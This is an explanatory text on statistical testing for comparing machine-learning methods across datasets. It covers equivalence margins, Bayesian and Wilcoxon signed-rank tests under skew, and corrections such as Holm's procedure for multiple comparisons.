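Researchers have to set the margin, the largest difference that counts as equal, before they see the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* makes this a rule for papers that claim two systems perform equally well, and says that a margin based on something concrete, such as an energy budget or a known noise level, is easier to defend than a round number. In its example, the researchers first declare that a difference of up to 2 percent in average latency (waiting time) counts as the same. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference then runs from −1.1 to +1.4 percent, which is entirely within the margin, so the claim of equal performance holds. A non-significant p-value could not have supported the claim, because a small or noisy study can easily produce one even when the systems differ.

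The C4.5 comparison is less conclusive. Suppose the researcher had decided beforehand that tuning m is worthwhile if it raises the average AUC by at least 0.01, which means correctly ranking one more in every 100 pairs of one positive and one negative case. The mean gain was 0.0155, but its 95 percent confidence interval, based on the t-distribution, runs from 0.004 to 0.027 and so includes gains below that threshold.

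The interval excludes zero, so the gain is probably real. But it includes values above and below 0.01, so 14 datasets aren't enough to tell whether tuning is worth it. The interval is more useful here than the label "negligible" or "large", and it shows that more datasets are needed.

If the researcher had chosen the threshold after seeing the interval, setting it at 0.003 would have made the same data count as a clear success.

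### The Bayesian signed-rank test

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017) build the smallest difference that matters into the test. They argue that machine learning should abandon null hypothesis tests because two different classifiers almost never have exactly equal accuracy, so the null hypothesis is almost always false before anyone collects data. One co-author, Demšar, had recommended the ordinary signed-rank test in his 2006 paper.

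Their replacement uses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classification accuracy, they set it at one percentage point either way. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to give a probability for each of three hypotheses: A is practically better, B is practically better, or the two are practically equivalent.

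The calculation resembles the one behind the pseudomedian.

1. Give each dataset a random weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The prior enters as one extra, made-up dataset with a difference of zero and half the usual influence.
2. Take the average of every pair of differences, each difference also being paired with itself, and weight it by the product of the two datasets' weights.
3. Add up the weight of the averages that fall below the region, inside it and above it, and note which of the three totals is largest.
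4. Repeat with new random weights 150,000 times. The share of repetitions in which each total is largest is the probability of that hypothesis.

Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with AODE, a refinement of it, on 54 datasets. The ordinary signed-rank test gave a p-value of about 0.000001 in favour of AODE. The Bayesian test gave a probability of 0.897 that AODE is practically better, 0.103 that the two are equivalent, and 0.000 that naive Bayes is practically better. AODE almost certainly has some advantage, but the advantage has about a one in ten chance of being too small to matter.

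The contrast was sharper for J48, a version of C4.5, and its variant J48 grafted. The ordinary test found a highly significant difference between them, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000, while the Bayesian test gave a probability of 1.000 that they are practically equivalent. The Bayesian test can also support equivalence when the p-value is high, which the ordinary test never can. For example, AODE and another relative of naive Bayes had a p-value of 0.654 and a probability of equivalence of 0.956.

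Benavoli and colleagues suggest announcing a decision when one of the probabilities exceeds 0.95. This threshold follows if the loss from a wrong decision is 20 times the loss from making no decision. They admit that the rule brings back some of the black-and-white thinking they criticise, though a researcher who assigns different losses can justify a different threshold.

The prior had little influence on this result. With the prior's made-up dataset set to a difference of zero, the probability that AODE is practically better was 0.897. Setting it to an extreme win for one side or the other changed that probability to 0.888 or 0.904.

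The width of the region matters much more. The paper calls one percentage point a reasonable choice for classification but doesn't derive it, and notes in a footnote that other domains may need a different value. A one-point gain also matters more when accuracy is already high, since going from 98 to 99 percent halves the errors.

The results for the 14 datasets depend heavily on the width. The table gives approximate probabilities for three regions, using the paper's prior. The probability that A is practically better is essentially zero in each case.

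| Region, in AUC | B practically better | Practically equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.005 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| ±0.01 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| ±0.02 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A researcher could choose either the region or the set of labels to get a preferred answer. But a region of ±0.01 AUC is a claim about which differences matter, and a reader who knows the application can dispute it. A reader has no comparable way to dispute 0.147 as the point where "small" begins. If the paper also reports each variant's score on each dataset, a reader who prefers ±0.005 can rerun the test with that region.

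## What outliers and skewed differences do to the verdict

A few of the 14 datasets account for most of B's total gain over A, so one unusual result can change the verdict. How much it changes depends on the test.

### Changing one dataset out of fourteen

Suppose B had gained 0.210 on lymphography instead of 0.063, raising its AUC there to 0.985, and the other 13 differences had stayed the same. B would look better than before, so the evidence in its favour should be at least as strong.

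The signed-rank test gives the same result. Lymphography already had the largest difference and the top rank of 14, so a bigger gain leaves the rank sums at 93 and 12 and the p-value at 0.0085. The t-test's p-value, however, rises from 0.014 to 0.10. The mean gain grows from 0.0155 to 0.026, but the standard deviation of the differences grows proportionally more, from 0.020 to 0.055, so t falls from 2.85 to 1.77.

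An outlier inflates the standard error and so, as Demšar notes, reduces the t-test's power. If the gain on one dataset grew without limit, t would approach 1 and the p-value would approach 0.34. AUC is bounded, so its gains cannot grow this way, but an error measured in dollars or degrees has no upper limit.

Benavoli and colleagues call the signed-rank test robust to outliers, but this applies only to an outlier's size, not its sign. Suppose B had instead lost 0.300 on lymphography, ending with an AUC of 0.475, slightly worse than random guessing. Rank 14 then moves from R+ to R−, raising R− from 12 to 26. This exceeds the critical value of 21, so the test no longer rejects the null hypothesis (p = 0.10). B's mean difference is now −0.010, which puts A ahead on average, while the median falls only from 0.008 to 0.0065.

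A loss of 0.048 on lymphography would have given the same rank sums and p-value, because it would also be the largest difference. B would then still be ahead by 0.0076 on average. The test result alone doesn't show whether a loss was modest or severe.

### Eighteen small gains and two collapses

The Wilcoxon test can also favour the variant with the lower average, for example when variant B scores higher on 18 of 20 datasets, by 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.018, but lower on the other two, by 0.100 and 0.120.

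The two losses have ranks 19 and 20, so R− is 39 and R+ is 171. R− is below 52, the critical value for 20 datasets, so the test rejects the null hypothesis in B's favour, with an exact p-value of 0.012. The rank-biserial correlation is 0.63, which is large by all the usual cut-offs. But the gains add up to 0.171 and the losses to 0.220, so B is worse by about 0.0025 on average, and a t-test on the same differences gives a p-value of 0.77.

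The tests disagree because ranking compresses the differences. The loss of 0.120 is nearly seven times as large as the gain of 0.018, but their ranks are 20 and 18.

Both summaries are correct, and the choice between them depends on what someone plans to do with B. B gains an average of 0.0095 on 18 datasets and loses an average of 0.110 on the other two. At those rates, B has the better average only if it collapses on fewer than about 8 percent of datasets. It collapsed on 10 percent of these 20, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 32 percent. Leaving out the dataset where B lost 0.120 would change its average difference from −0.0025 to +0.0037. Twenty datasets are too few to tell which variant has the better average.

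A company that must install one variant for hundreds of customers, without being able to check each one, should worry about the collapses. A researcher who can try both variants on validation data and use A when B fails would avoid most of the losses, so the 18 small gains matter more to them.

### What the test locates when the differences are skewed

The signed-rank p-value is calculated by counting sign patterns, and this count is valid only if the differences are symmetric about zero. If B has many small gains and a few large losses, the low ranks mostly have plus signs and the high ranks often have minus signs. The two rank sums can then be far apart even though the average difference is zero.

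Without symmetry, the test concerns the pseudomedian, the median of the averages of all pairs of differences. The 20 differences above give 210 such averages, of which 171 are positive (R+) and 39 are negative (R−). The test rejects the null hypothesis when positive averages greatly outnumber negative ones, or the reverse. According to *Multivariate Symmetry* (2023), the test will, with enough pairs, detect any case where the probability that two random differences have a positive sum is not one half. The pseudomedian is zero when that probability is one half.

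Of the 25 statistics textbooks in Urbano's review, 11 describe the signed-rank test as a test of the median, and so does Urbano. That description holds only when the differences are symmetric, because the median and the pseudomedian are then equal. When the differences are asymmetric, the median can be positive while the pseudomedian is zero or negative, as Lumley (2010) points out in *Wilcoxon signed rank test and its requirements*.

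Suppose B beats A on 13 of 20 datasets, by 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.013, and loses by more than 0.013 on each of the other seven. The median difference is +0.0035, which favours B. But the seven losses are the largest differences, so they take the top seven ranks, and R− is 119 against 91 for R+. This result leans towards A but is far from significant. With the same proportions on enough datasets, the test would reject the null hypothesis in A's favour.

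Lumley also warns against confusing the median difference with the difference between two medians. For means, the two are always equal. On the 14 datasets, the median score is 0.8285 for A and 0.863 for B, a gap of 0.0345, but the median of the paired differences is 0.008. Readers who see each variant's median score printed above a paired test may therefore infer a gain about four times the typical one.

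It is less clear whether the signed-rank test is at least a valid test of the pseudomedian. Lumley argues that it needs no further assumptions for that purpose. But *The robusTest package* (Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that the statistic's variance also depends on the shape of the distribution, so the usual p-values can be wrong even when the pseudomedian is zero.

Skewed differences can make the signed-rank test reject too often, although the excess is modest in the following example. Suppose B gains a little on 70.7 percent of datasets and loses heavily on the rest. The average difference for a random pair of datasets is then positive only when both show gains, which happens half the time (0.707² ≈ 0.5), so the pseudomedian, the median of these pairwise averages, is zero. The variance of the rank sum is about 24 percent higher than it would be if the differences were symmetric.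 With many datasets, the test would therefore reject at the 0.05 level about 8 percent of the time.

Ammous and colleagues correct this by estimating the variance from the differences. Their version, the R function `wilcoxtest`, is valid only for large samples. On the 20 datasets with two collapses, it gives z = 2.46 and a p-value of 0.014, almost the same as before. The correction makes the p-value more reliable for the pseudomedian (0.0085 here), but the test is still not a test of the mean.

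### Checking for symmetry

Benavoli and colleagues accept that the signed-rank test is miscalibrated if the differences aren't symmetric. They say that, strictly speaking, a researcher should test for symmetry first and run the signed-rank test only if the differences pass. They don't do this because it would make the procedure cumbersome and require a correction for multiple tests. Passing the symmetry test also wouldn't prove that the differences are symmetric.

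Small samples make the problem worse. Demšar notes the irony that the t-test needs normal differences when there are few datasets, yet few datasets are not enough to check for normality. Likewise, the signed-rank test assumes symmetric differences, and few datasets are not enough to check for symmetry. Skewness, a standard measure of asymmetry, averages the cubed deviations from the mean, in units of the standard deviation, and equals zero for a symmetric distribution. For the 14 C4.5 differences it is about 1.1, but lymphography accounts for most of that, and a sample of 14 from a symmetric distribution can easily contain one large value.

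According to Lumley, the test would also be informative about medians, even without symmetry, if the change helped everyone or harmed everyone, apart from measurement error. That assumption is sometimes reasonable for models. Doubling the training data, for example, should rarely make a model worse. It is less plausible for a setting like m, which can suit some datasets and not others.

### Urbano's case against the test

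Urbano's first piece of evidence against using the signed-rank test in information retrieval is a review of 25 textbooks. Eighteen say that non-parametric methods, which include the signed-rank test, make no assumptions of some kind, and nine call these methods distribution-free. About half of the books don't mention that the signed-rank test assumes symmetry. Many recommend it whenever the data aren't normal, which includes skewed data.

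He then measured how skewed real differences are, using data from TREC, a series of evaluations in which research groups run their search systems on shared topics. Pairing the systems within each evaluation gave 53,703 sets of differences, and he scored each with four common measures of search quality. At 50 topics, the absolute skewness was above 0.5 in about half of the sets, above 1 in a quarter and above 1.5 in a tenth. Chance doesn't explain this, because symmetric distributions with equally heavy tails would have produced much less skewness.

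Urbano simulated differences with a true mean of zero and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. The first simulation used one skewed distribution. With 50 topics, the signed-rank test rejected in 11.7 percent of samples and the t-test in 5.6 percent. With 500 topics, the rates were 62.9 and 5.2 percent, and with 5,000 the signed-rank test rejected in every sample. A second simulation varied the skewness. Each cell in this table shows the t-test's error rate followed by the signed-rank test's.

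| Skewness | 5 topics | 50 topics | 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.052 / 0 | 0.051 / 0.052 | 0.051 / 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 / 0 | 0.052 / 0.061 | 0.051 / 0.156 |
| 1 | 0.070 / 0 | 0.054 / 0.092 | 0.051 / 0.452 |
| 1.5 | 0.087 / 0 | 0.058 / 0.141 | 0.051 / 0.757 |
| 3 | 0.136 / 0 | 0.075 / 0.316 | 0.054 / 0.992 |

The rates for five topics are zero because five pairs limit how small the p-value can get. Other departures from normality did little harm. With 50 or more topics, the false-positive rates of both tests stayed close to 5 percent when the distribution had very heavy tails, very light tails or only a few possible values.

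When differences are skewed, more data make the signed-rank test worse as a test of whether the mean difference is zero. Skew shifts the expected rank sum R+ away from its balance point by a roughly fixed proportion, while random variation shrinks relative to the rank sum. For example, an exponential distribution shifted to have a mean of zero has a skewness of 2 and produces many small losses and a few large gains. Two random differences from it have a positive sum only 41 percent of the time. With 14 datasets, the expected value of R+ is 0.65 standard deviations below the balance point of 52.5. The gap grows to 1.2 standard deviations with 50 datasets and 3.6 with 500.

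Urbano has no results between five and 50 topics, the range of most comparisons of models across datasets. For the exponential example, a normal approximation puts the signed-rank test's error rate at roughly 10 percent with 14 datasets, compared with 22 percent with 50. The inflation is therefore smaller at 10 to 20 datasets, but an error rate twice the nominal one is not negligible. The t-test can also have an inflated error rate with few datasets. At five topics, its error rate was 8.7 percent for a skewness of 1.5 and 13.6 percent for a skewness of 3, because it requires the sample mean to be roughly normal, and small samples of skewed data don't guarantee that.

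In an earlier simulation, *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They fitted statistical models to the scores of real pairs of search systems, then gave both systems in each pair the same score distribution so that their true averages were equal. The models still reproduced how the two systems' scores varied together across topics. They computed more than 500 million p-values from these models. The t-test kept its error rate at 5 percent, while the signed-rank test exceeded its nominal rate, and the excess tended to grow with the number of topics.

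They also counted how often a test correctly detected a difference but got its direction wrong, as the signed-rank test would in the example with two collapses if B really were worse on average. The signed-rank test and the sign test made this mistake more often than the t-test, and both became less reliable as topics were added.

### The replies

Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, recommend the signed-rank test and the sign test for the same field. They also simulated search systems, so they knew when the null hypothesis was true. They modelled the scores that each of 268 systems gave to relevant and irrelevant documents on each of 50 queries. They drew two sets of results from the same model to represent no difference, and raised the average score of relevant documents in one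 model by up to 30 percent to represent a real difference.

When there was no difference, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis about 5 percent of the time, as it should. When there was a difference, the signed-rank and sign tests detected it more often than the t-test did. Parapar and colleagues conclude that researchers who give up these two tests will miss real improvements in search technology.

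Urbano replies that their simulation could not have revealed the problem, because two sets of results from one model are interchangeable and the differences between them are therefore symmetric. He is right, but the disagreement is partly about what "no difference" means. If it means that A and B are effectively the same system, the differences are symmetric and the signed-rank test is valid. If it means that two different systems have the same average, the differences can be skewed and the test's error rate can be far too high. Researchers who compare a new method with an old one usually know that the two are different, so rejecting the first hypothesis is rarely interesting.

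The simulation by Parapar and colleagues also favours tests that mostly count wins. In its underlying model, the better system is better on every query, and its score falls on some queries only because of random variation. Real changes often help some queries and hurt others, which makes it harder for such tests to detect an improvement. This may be one reason why Urbano and colleagues found the sign test the least powerful of the five tests they compared, while Parapar and colleagues found it among the most powerful.

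Urbano also describes a disagreement about priorities. Conventionally, researchers require a test to keep its error rate at the promised level before they consider its power. According to Urbano, Parapar et al. would accept a slightly higher error rate if it speeds up innovation. He argues that the signed-rank test's error rates on skewed data are too high even by that standard.

Demšar offers a different defence, arguing that the mean may be the wrong thing to test. He objects to averages because he prefers a classifier that does well on as many problems as possible, as he thinks most researchers do. He also doubts that scores on unrelated datasets are comparable, and if they aren't, neither the average nor a test of it means much. He accepts that averaging can make sense for related problems, such as databases about one disease from several hospitals.

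This defence works better in machine learning than in Urbano's field. Search topics in one evaluation share a document collection and a quality measure, and researchers there usually ask which system has the higher average over topics. Datasets from a public repository may have little in common beyond the metric. If the average score over them is meaningless, it matters less that the signed-rank test is misleading about it.

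Many papers, however, print each method's average score in the last row of a table with a signed-rank p-value beside it. Readers take the p-value as evidence about the averages, but it may not be when the differences are skewed. In the example with two collapses, such a table would show A with the higher average and a p-value of 0.012 in B's favour. Researchers should test any averages they report, or leave them out of the summary if they consider them meaningless.

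Researchers who accept Demšar's argument still need to look at large losses. Someone who prefers classifiers that behave well on many problems could object to a variant that fails badly on one problem in ten, but ranks limit how much those failures affect the test. If a loss of 0.120 makes a model useless, the researcher needs to report it separately, whatever the test result.

### Alternatives for skewed differences

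Plotting the differences is the easiest remedy and should come first. One dot per dataset along a line, with zero marked, is enough. The plot for the 14 datasets shows a cluster near zero and three dots trailing off to the right, while the plot for the 20 datasets shows 18 dots close to zero and two far to the left, a pattern no summary statistic would reveal as clearly. A reader can then judge whether the mean, the median or neither describes the results.

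#### Log ratios

Skew often comes from the scale of the scores, particularly for errors with no upper limit. Suppose a forecasting model has errors below 100 on nine datasets and an error of 900 on the tenth. Variant B cuts the error by about 5 percent on the first nine and raises it by 2 percent on the tenth. In raw units, each of the nine gains is at most 5, while the loss is 18, so the loss gets the highest rank, 10. This makes R− 10 and the p-value 0.084.

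The log ratio, log(A's error / B's error), measures the relative difference between the two errors. It is about 0.05 for each of the nine gains and −0.02 for the loss, so the loss now has rank 1 and the p-value falls to 0.0039. Squaring the errors before subtracting them would make the large dataset dominate the raw differences even more.

The log ratio reflects the percentage by which B reduces the error rather than the absolute amount, so it suits cases where the percentage is more meaningful. It is undefined if either error is zero, as on mushroom, where both variants have a perfect AUC and therefore zero error. Demšar questions the usefulness of logarithms for scores like accuracy, since averaging logged scores is still averaging. A variant that multiplies the error by ten on two datasets will also still have two large losses after taking logs.

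#### Permutation tests

A researcher who wants to test the mean without assuming normal differences can use a permutation test, which calculates the mean for every possible combination of signs on the differences. The p-value is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The signed-rank test does the same with ranks in place of the differences.

For the 14 datasets, 30 of the 4,096 patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.0073. With 50 topics there are too many patterns to list, so Urbano and colleagues drew a million at random, which is enough to estimate a p-value near 0.05 to within about 0.0003.

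The permutation test also assumes symmetry. *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (2025) states that Fisher's sign-flipping test assumes the observations are symmetric about their mean under the null hypothesis. They don't need to be normal, and their variances may differ, which is useful because scores on small datasets are noisier than scores on large ones.

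Skew does less damage to the permutation test than to the signed-rank test. If the true mean is zero, the observed mean varies around zero whatever the shape of the distribution. Flipping the signs produces means that also vary around zero, by about the same amount when the sample is large. Skew moves the centre of the signed-rank sum, however, even when the true mean is zero. In the simulation by Urbano and colleagues, the permutation test's error rate stayed at 5 percent and its results agreed closely with the t-test's.

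#### Bootstrap tests

The bootstrap version resamples the observed differences with replacement and records the mean of each new sample. After many repetitions, it shifts the distribution of these means to centre on zero. The p-value is the share of shifted means at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

This version doesn't assume symmetry, but it relies on the sample to represent the population, including its rare events. With 20 datasets and two collapses, about 12 percent of the resamples (0.9²⁰) would contain neither collapse. If the sample contained no collapses, none of the resamples would either. Urbano and colleagues found that the bootstrap rejects true null hypotheses slightly too often, 5.9 percent of the time with 50 topics at the 0.05 level. The bias was worse with fewer topics, and they advise against the method unless the sample is large.

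Urbano notes that nobody has yet tested permutation and bootstrap methods under increasing skew, as he did for the t-test and the signed-rank test.

#### The sign test

The sign test does not require the differences to be symmetric or commensurable. It suits a researcher who claims that B usually beats A. For other purposes, ignoring the size of the differences is a serious flaw. When B wins on 18 datasets and collapses on two, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.0004, the strongest evidence for B from any of the tests.

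The table compares the four tests on the 14 actual differences, the two altered versions, and the 20 differences with two collapses. The sign test leaves out ties.

| Test | 14 datasets | Gain of 0.210 on lymphography | Loss of 0.300 on lymphography | 18 gains, two collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank | 0.0085 | 0.0085 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| t-test | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Permutation test of the mean | 0.0073 | 0.0073 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
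| Sign test | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |

Unlike the t-test, the permutation test is unaffected by the larger gain on lymphography. The sign patterns at least as extreme as the observed one have minus signs only on a few small differences, and the larger gain doesn't change that set. When B collapses, a single difference of 0.300 dominates the mean in every pattern, and nearly all patterns have a mean further from zero than the observed −0.010.

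In the last column, the p-values range from 0.0004 in B's favour to 0.77 with A slightly ahead. A researcher who ran all four tests and reported only the most favourable result could present the same 20 datasets as strong evidence for B or as showing no significant difference. Researchers can avoid this by deciding before the experiment whether the claim concerns the average gain, the typical gain or the number of wins, and choosing the test that matches it.

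## Comparing more than two variants

Demšar also tuned C4.5's cf setting, which controls how much of a tree the program prunes after growing it, and tuned both m and cf in a fourth variant. All four variants ran on the same 14 datasets. Comparing every pair takes six signed-rank tests, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

### Why many tests produce false wins

Demšar warns against comparing seven algorithms with all 21 paired tests and then listing the significant ones. If the seven are equally good, each test has a 5 percent chance of rejecting its null hypothesis, so the researcher should expect 21 × 0.05 = 1.05 false wins. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false win would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66 percent.

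The 21 tests are not independent, because A against B and A against C both use A's scores. With many datasets and roughly normal scores, this overlap lowers the chance of at least one false win to about 44 percent. The expected number of false wins is still 1.05, but they tend to cluster, because a variant that got lucky on these datasets will often beat several others at once.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one Type I error in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5 percent by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the 21 tests would need a p-value of 0.0024 or less. The correction is weak because it allows for the worst case, in which no two Type I errors occur together. Demšar attributes the weakness to an assumption that the hypotheses are independent, but the correction does not require that assumption.

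### Holm's step-down procedure

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses. For m tests it works as follows.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is no larger than that, reject its null hypothesis.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and reject nothing from there on.

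Demšar applies it to the three tuned variants, each compared with the untuned C4.5.

| Tuned setting | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| m and cf | 0.016 | 0.017 | reject |
| m | 0.019 | 0.025 | reject |
| cf | 0.607 | 0.050 | stop |

Bonferroni would hold all three to 0.017 and miss the gain from tuning m alone.

Even with rising thresholds, the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis is at most 5 percent. Suppose n of the null hypotheses are true. Until Holm's procedure rejects one of them, at least n hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/n. The first false rejection therefore requires one of the n true hypotheses to have a p-value of 0.05/n or less, and the chance of that is at most n × 0.05/n, or 5 percent.

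The p-values in the table come from average ranks across all four variants, not from signed-rank tests. Signed-rank tests on the same scores, with zero differences dropped, give p-values of 0.0073 for tuning m, 0.0125 for tuning both settings and about 0.9 for tuning cf. Holm's procedure still rejects the same two hypotheses, but the evidence is now stronger for tuning m alone than for tuning both.

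### Average ranks and the critical-difference diagram

To get average ranks, a researcher ranks the k variants on each dataset, giving 1 to the best and k to the worst, and averages each variant's ranks over the N datasets. The untuned C4.5 has an average rank of 3.143. Tuning cf gives 2.893, tuning m gives 2.000 and tuning both gives 1.964. If all four were equally good, each average would be close to 2.5. The Friedman test measures how far the averages R_j stray from that value:

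χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR_j² − k(k + 1)²/4]

The Friedman statistic here is 9.28. Demšar converts it to a less conservative statistic of 3.69, which exceeds the critical value of 2.85, so at least some of the variants differ.

To find out which ones, he uses the Nemenyi test. Two variants differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

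The value of q grows with the number of variants and is 2.569 for four variants at the 0.05 level, which makes the critical difference 1.25. The widest gap between any two average ranks is 1.18, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any pair of variants, even though the Friedman test detects a difference among the four.

A critical-difference diagram places the variants along a line by average rank and uses bars to join groups of variants that do not differ significantly from one another, called cliques. According to *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026), current work on time-series classification still uses average ranks to position the variants, but uses signed-rank tests with Holm's correction to determine the cliques.

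### When other variants change the verdict

Signed-rank tests replaced mean-rank tests for post-hoc comparisons largely because of an objection in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015). Mean ranks depend on every variant in the study, so adding or removing a third variant can change the result of comparing A with B.

In an invented example, A has an accuracy of 50 percent on ten datasets and 80 percent on another ten, and B has the reverse. Neither is better overall, and a t-test, a signed-rank test and a sign test all give a p-value of 1. Three more algorithms are then added, which all score between A and B on the first ten datasets but not on the other ten. B now ranks four places above A on the first ten datasets and one place below it on the other ten. Their average ranks differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of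 1.4, so the difference between A and B is significant under the average-rank test.

The same thing happened with real classifiers on 54 datasets. The test statistic for naive Bayes against hidden naive Bayes, a more elaborate version, was 3.06 in one group of four classifiers and 2.46 in another, and the significance threshold was 2.64. The difference was significant in seven of the ten groups of four that contain both. The signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.0002 whatever the group.

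Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair with a signed-rank test, or with a sign test if the differences may not be symmetric, and then correcting for the number of tests. They also note that a researcher using average ranks could unintentionally favor a new algorithm by including several weakened copies of it. The copies rank between the new algorithm and a rival on datasets where the new algorithm wins, which widens its lead.

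Average ranks have one advantage over pairwise majorities, which is that they can be harder to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) counted how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to include in training to bring a model to the top of the leaderboard. On a benchmark of 24 tasks, the median was 12 tasks when pairwise majorities decided the order and 22 when the mean win rate did. Ordering by mean win rate is the same as ordering by average rank if there are no ties. Pairwise majorities can also form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A (*Beyond Arrow*, 2026), so a table of pairwise results may not contain a ranking.

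### All pairs or one baseline

Four variants give six pairs, three of which include the untuned C4.5. The table shows each pair's signed-rank p-value, with zero differences dropped, and its Holm threshold.

| Pair | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| untuned, m | 0.0073 | 0.0083 |
| untuned, both | 0.0125 | 0.0100 |
| cf, both | 0.022 | 0.0125 |
| m, cf | 0.057 | 0.0167 |
| m, both | 0.35 | 0.025 |
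| untuned, cf | about 0.9 | 0.050 |

Only the first pair passes the threshold. Tuning both settings was a significant improvement when the study made three comparisons, but it is not significant with six, although the scores are the same. The first pair's result is also fragile, because the p-value of 0.0085 from the standard table would miss the threshold.

Demšar therefore advises against testing all pairs when the question is whether a new method beats existing ones. With seven variants, comparing each of the others with a baseline takes six tests, while comparing all pairs takes 21. The researcher has to pick the baseline before seeing the results, because choosing the apparent winner afterwards amounts to comparing all the pairs.

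A review that proposes no method of its own has no natural baseline, so it compares every pair of methods. For this case, García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, recommend corrections that use the logical relations between the pairwise hypotheses. If A and B differ, C cannot equal both of them. With five classifiers there are ten hypotheses, and once one of them is false, at most six can still be true. Shaffer's procedure therefore sets the second threshold at 0.05/6 instead of Holm's 0.05/9. The Bergmann-Hommel procedure takes the same idea further but requires much more computation.

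In one comparison of five classifiers on 30 datasets, the Nemenyi test rejected four of the ten hypotheses, Holm's procedure five, Shaffer's six and Bergmann-Hommel's eight. The paper advises against the Nemenyi test because it misses obvious differences. Shaffer's and Bergmann-Hommel's procedures assume that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This assumption is less secure with signed-rank tests than with the average ranks used in that comparison, because two symmetric sets of differences can add up to a skewed one. A and C can then differ by the test's definition even though both match B. Holm's procedure does not rely on this assumption, so it is the safer choice with signed-rank tests.

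### When there are too few datasets to correct

With eight datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0078, which occurs when one variant beats the other on all eight. Holm's first threshold is 0.0083 for six comparisons and 0.0071 for seven, so with seven or more comparisons Holm's procedure cannot reject any null hypothesis, even if one variant beats every other on every dataset.

| Datasets | Most comparisons that still allow a rejection | Most variants, if comparing all pairs |
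|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 12 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 7 |
| 14 | 409 | 29 |

These limits assume a variant that never loses, so realistic results need more datasets. Small studies often place all the methods in a single clique. This was the usual outcome on the image datasets in *Algebraic Machine Learning for Small-to-Medium Datasets Is Competitive against Strong Standard Baselines* (2026), where the signed-rank tests mostly found no significant difference between any two methods.

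Abu-Shaira and Shi (2025), in *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets*, compared eight regression models on eight datasets. The best model, OLR-WA, had a lower error than five of its seven rivals on every dataset, but the Nemenyi test, with a critical difference of 3.71, found it significantly better than only three of the seven. Signed-rank tests with Holm's correction would not have found it significantly better than any. The signed-rank test is usually more powerful than the Nemenyi test, but with eight datasets its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0078, and Holm's correction for seven comparisons requires at least one p-value of 0.0071 or less.

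Abu-Shaira and Shi also focused on OLR-WA because it had the best average rank. Since that choice depended on the results, the correction should count 28 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0018. No result on eight datasets can reach that level. A researcher limited to eight datasets would do better to name one or two comparisons in advance.

### Reporting pairs without a correction

Holm's correction brings back some of the dependence on the pool. The signed-rank p-value for a pair stays the same, but the threshold depends on how many other tests there are and how small their p-values are. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, measured this effect using published results for 23 time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. They fixed four classifiers and added each of the 3,876 possible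 sets of four from the other 19. The fixed classifiers showed four different patterns of significant differences, depending on which others were added, and the most common pattern appeared in only 48 percent of the combinations.

Some researchers argue for controlling the error rate for each pair rather than for the whole study. With study-wide control, anyone who wants to claim that a new algorithm is "not significantly worse" than the best existing one can add more algorithms until the difference is no longer significant.

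Their alternative is the multi-comparison matrix, a grid with one row and one column per variant. Each cell gives the mean difference in score, the counts of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected signed-rank p-value. For the classifiers MultiROCKET and ROCKET, for example, the cell shows a gain of 0.0119 in accuracy, 63 wins, 10 ties, 35 losses and a p-value of 0.0023. The variants appear in order of average score, so adding another one never changes the order of the rest. Other researchers have also used the matrix. *A Standardized Benchmark for Skeleton-Based Rehabilitation Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2025), for example, uses it to compare nine models.

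The matrix shows the size of each difference, which a critical-difference diagram does not show. But it prints p-values below 0.05 in bold, which many readers will take to mean significant, although Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues ask them to treat the p-value only as a description. In their example with five classifiers, eight of the ten pairs are in bold, but only six would remain significant after Holm's correction. If nine models were equally good, an average of 1.8 of their 36 pairs would still have p-values below 0.05. Ordering models by average score also assumes that scores are comparable across datasets, which Demšar doubted. The matrix is probably best used as a record of the raw p-values, from which readers can apply Holm's correction to the comparisons that matter to them.

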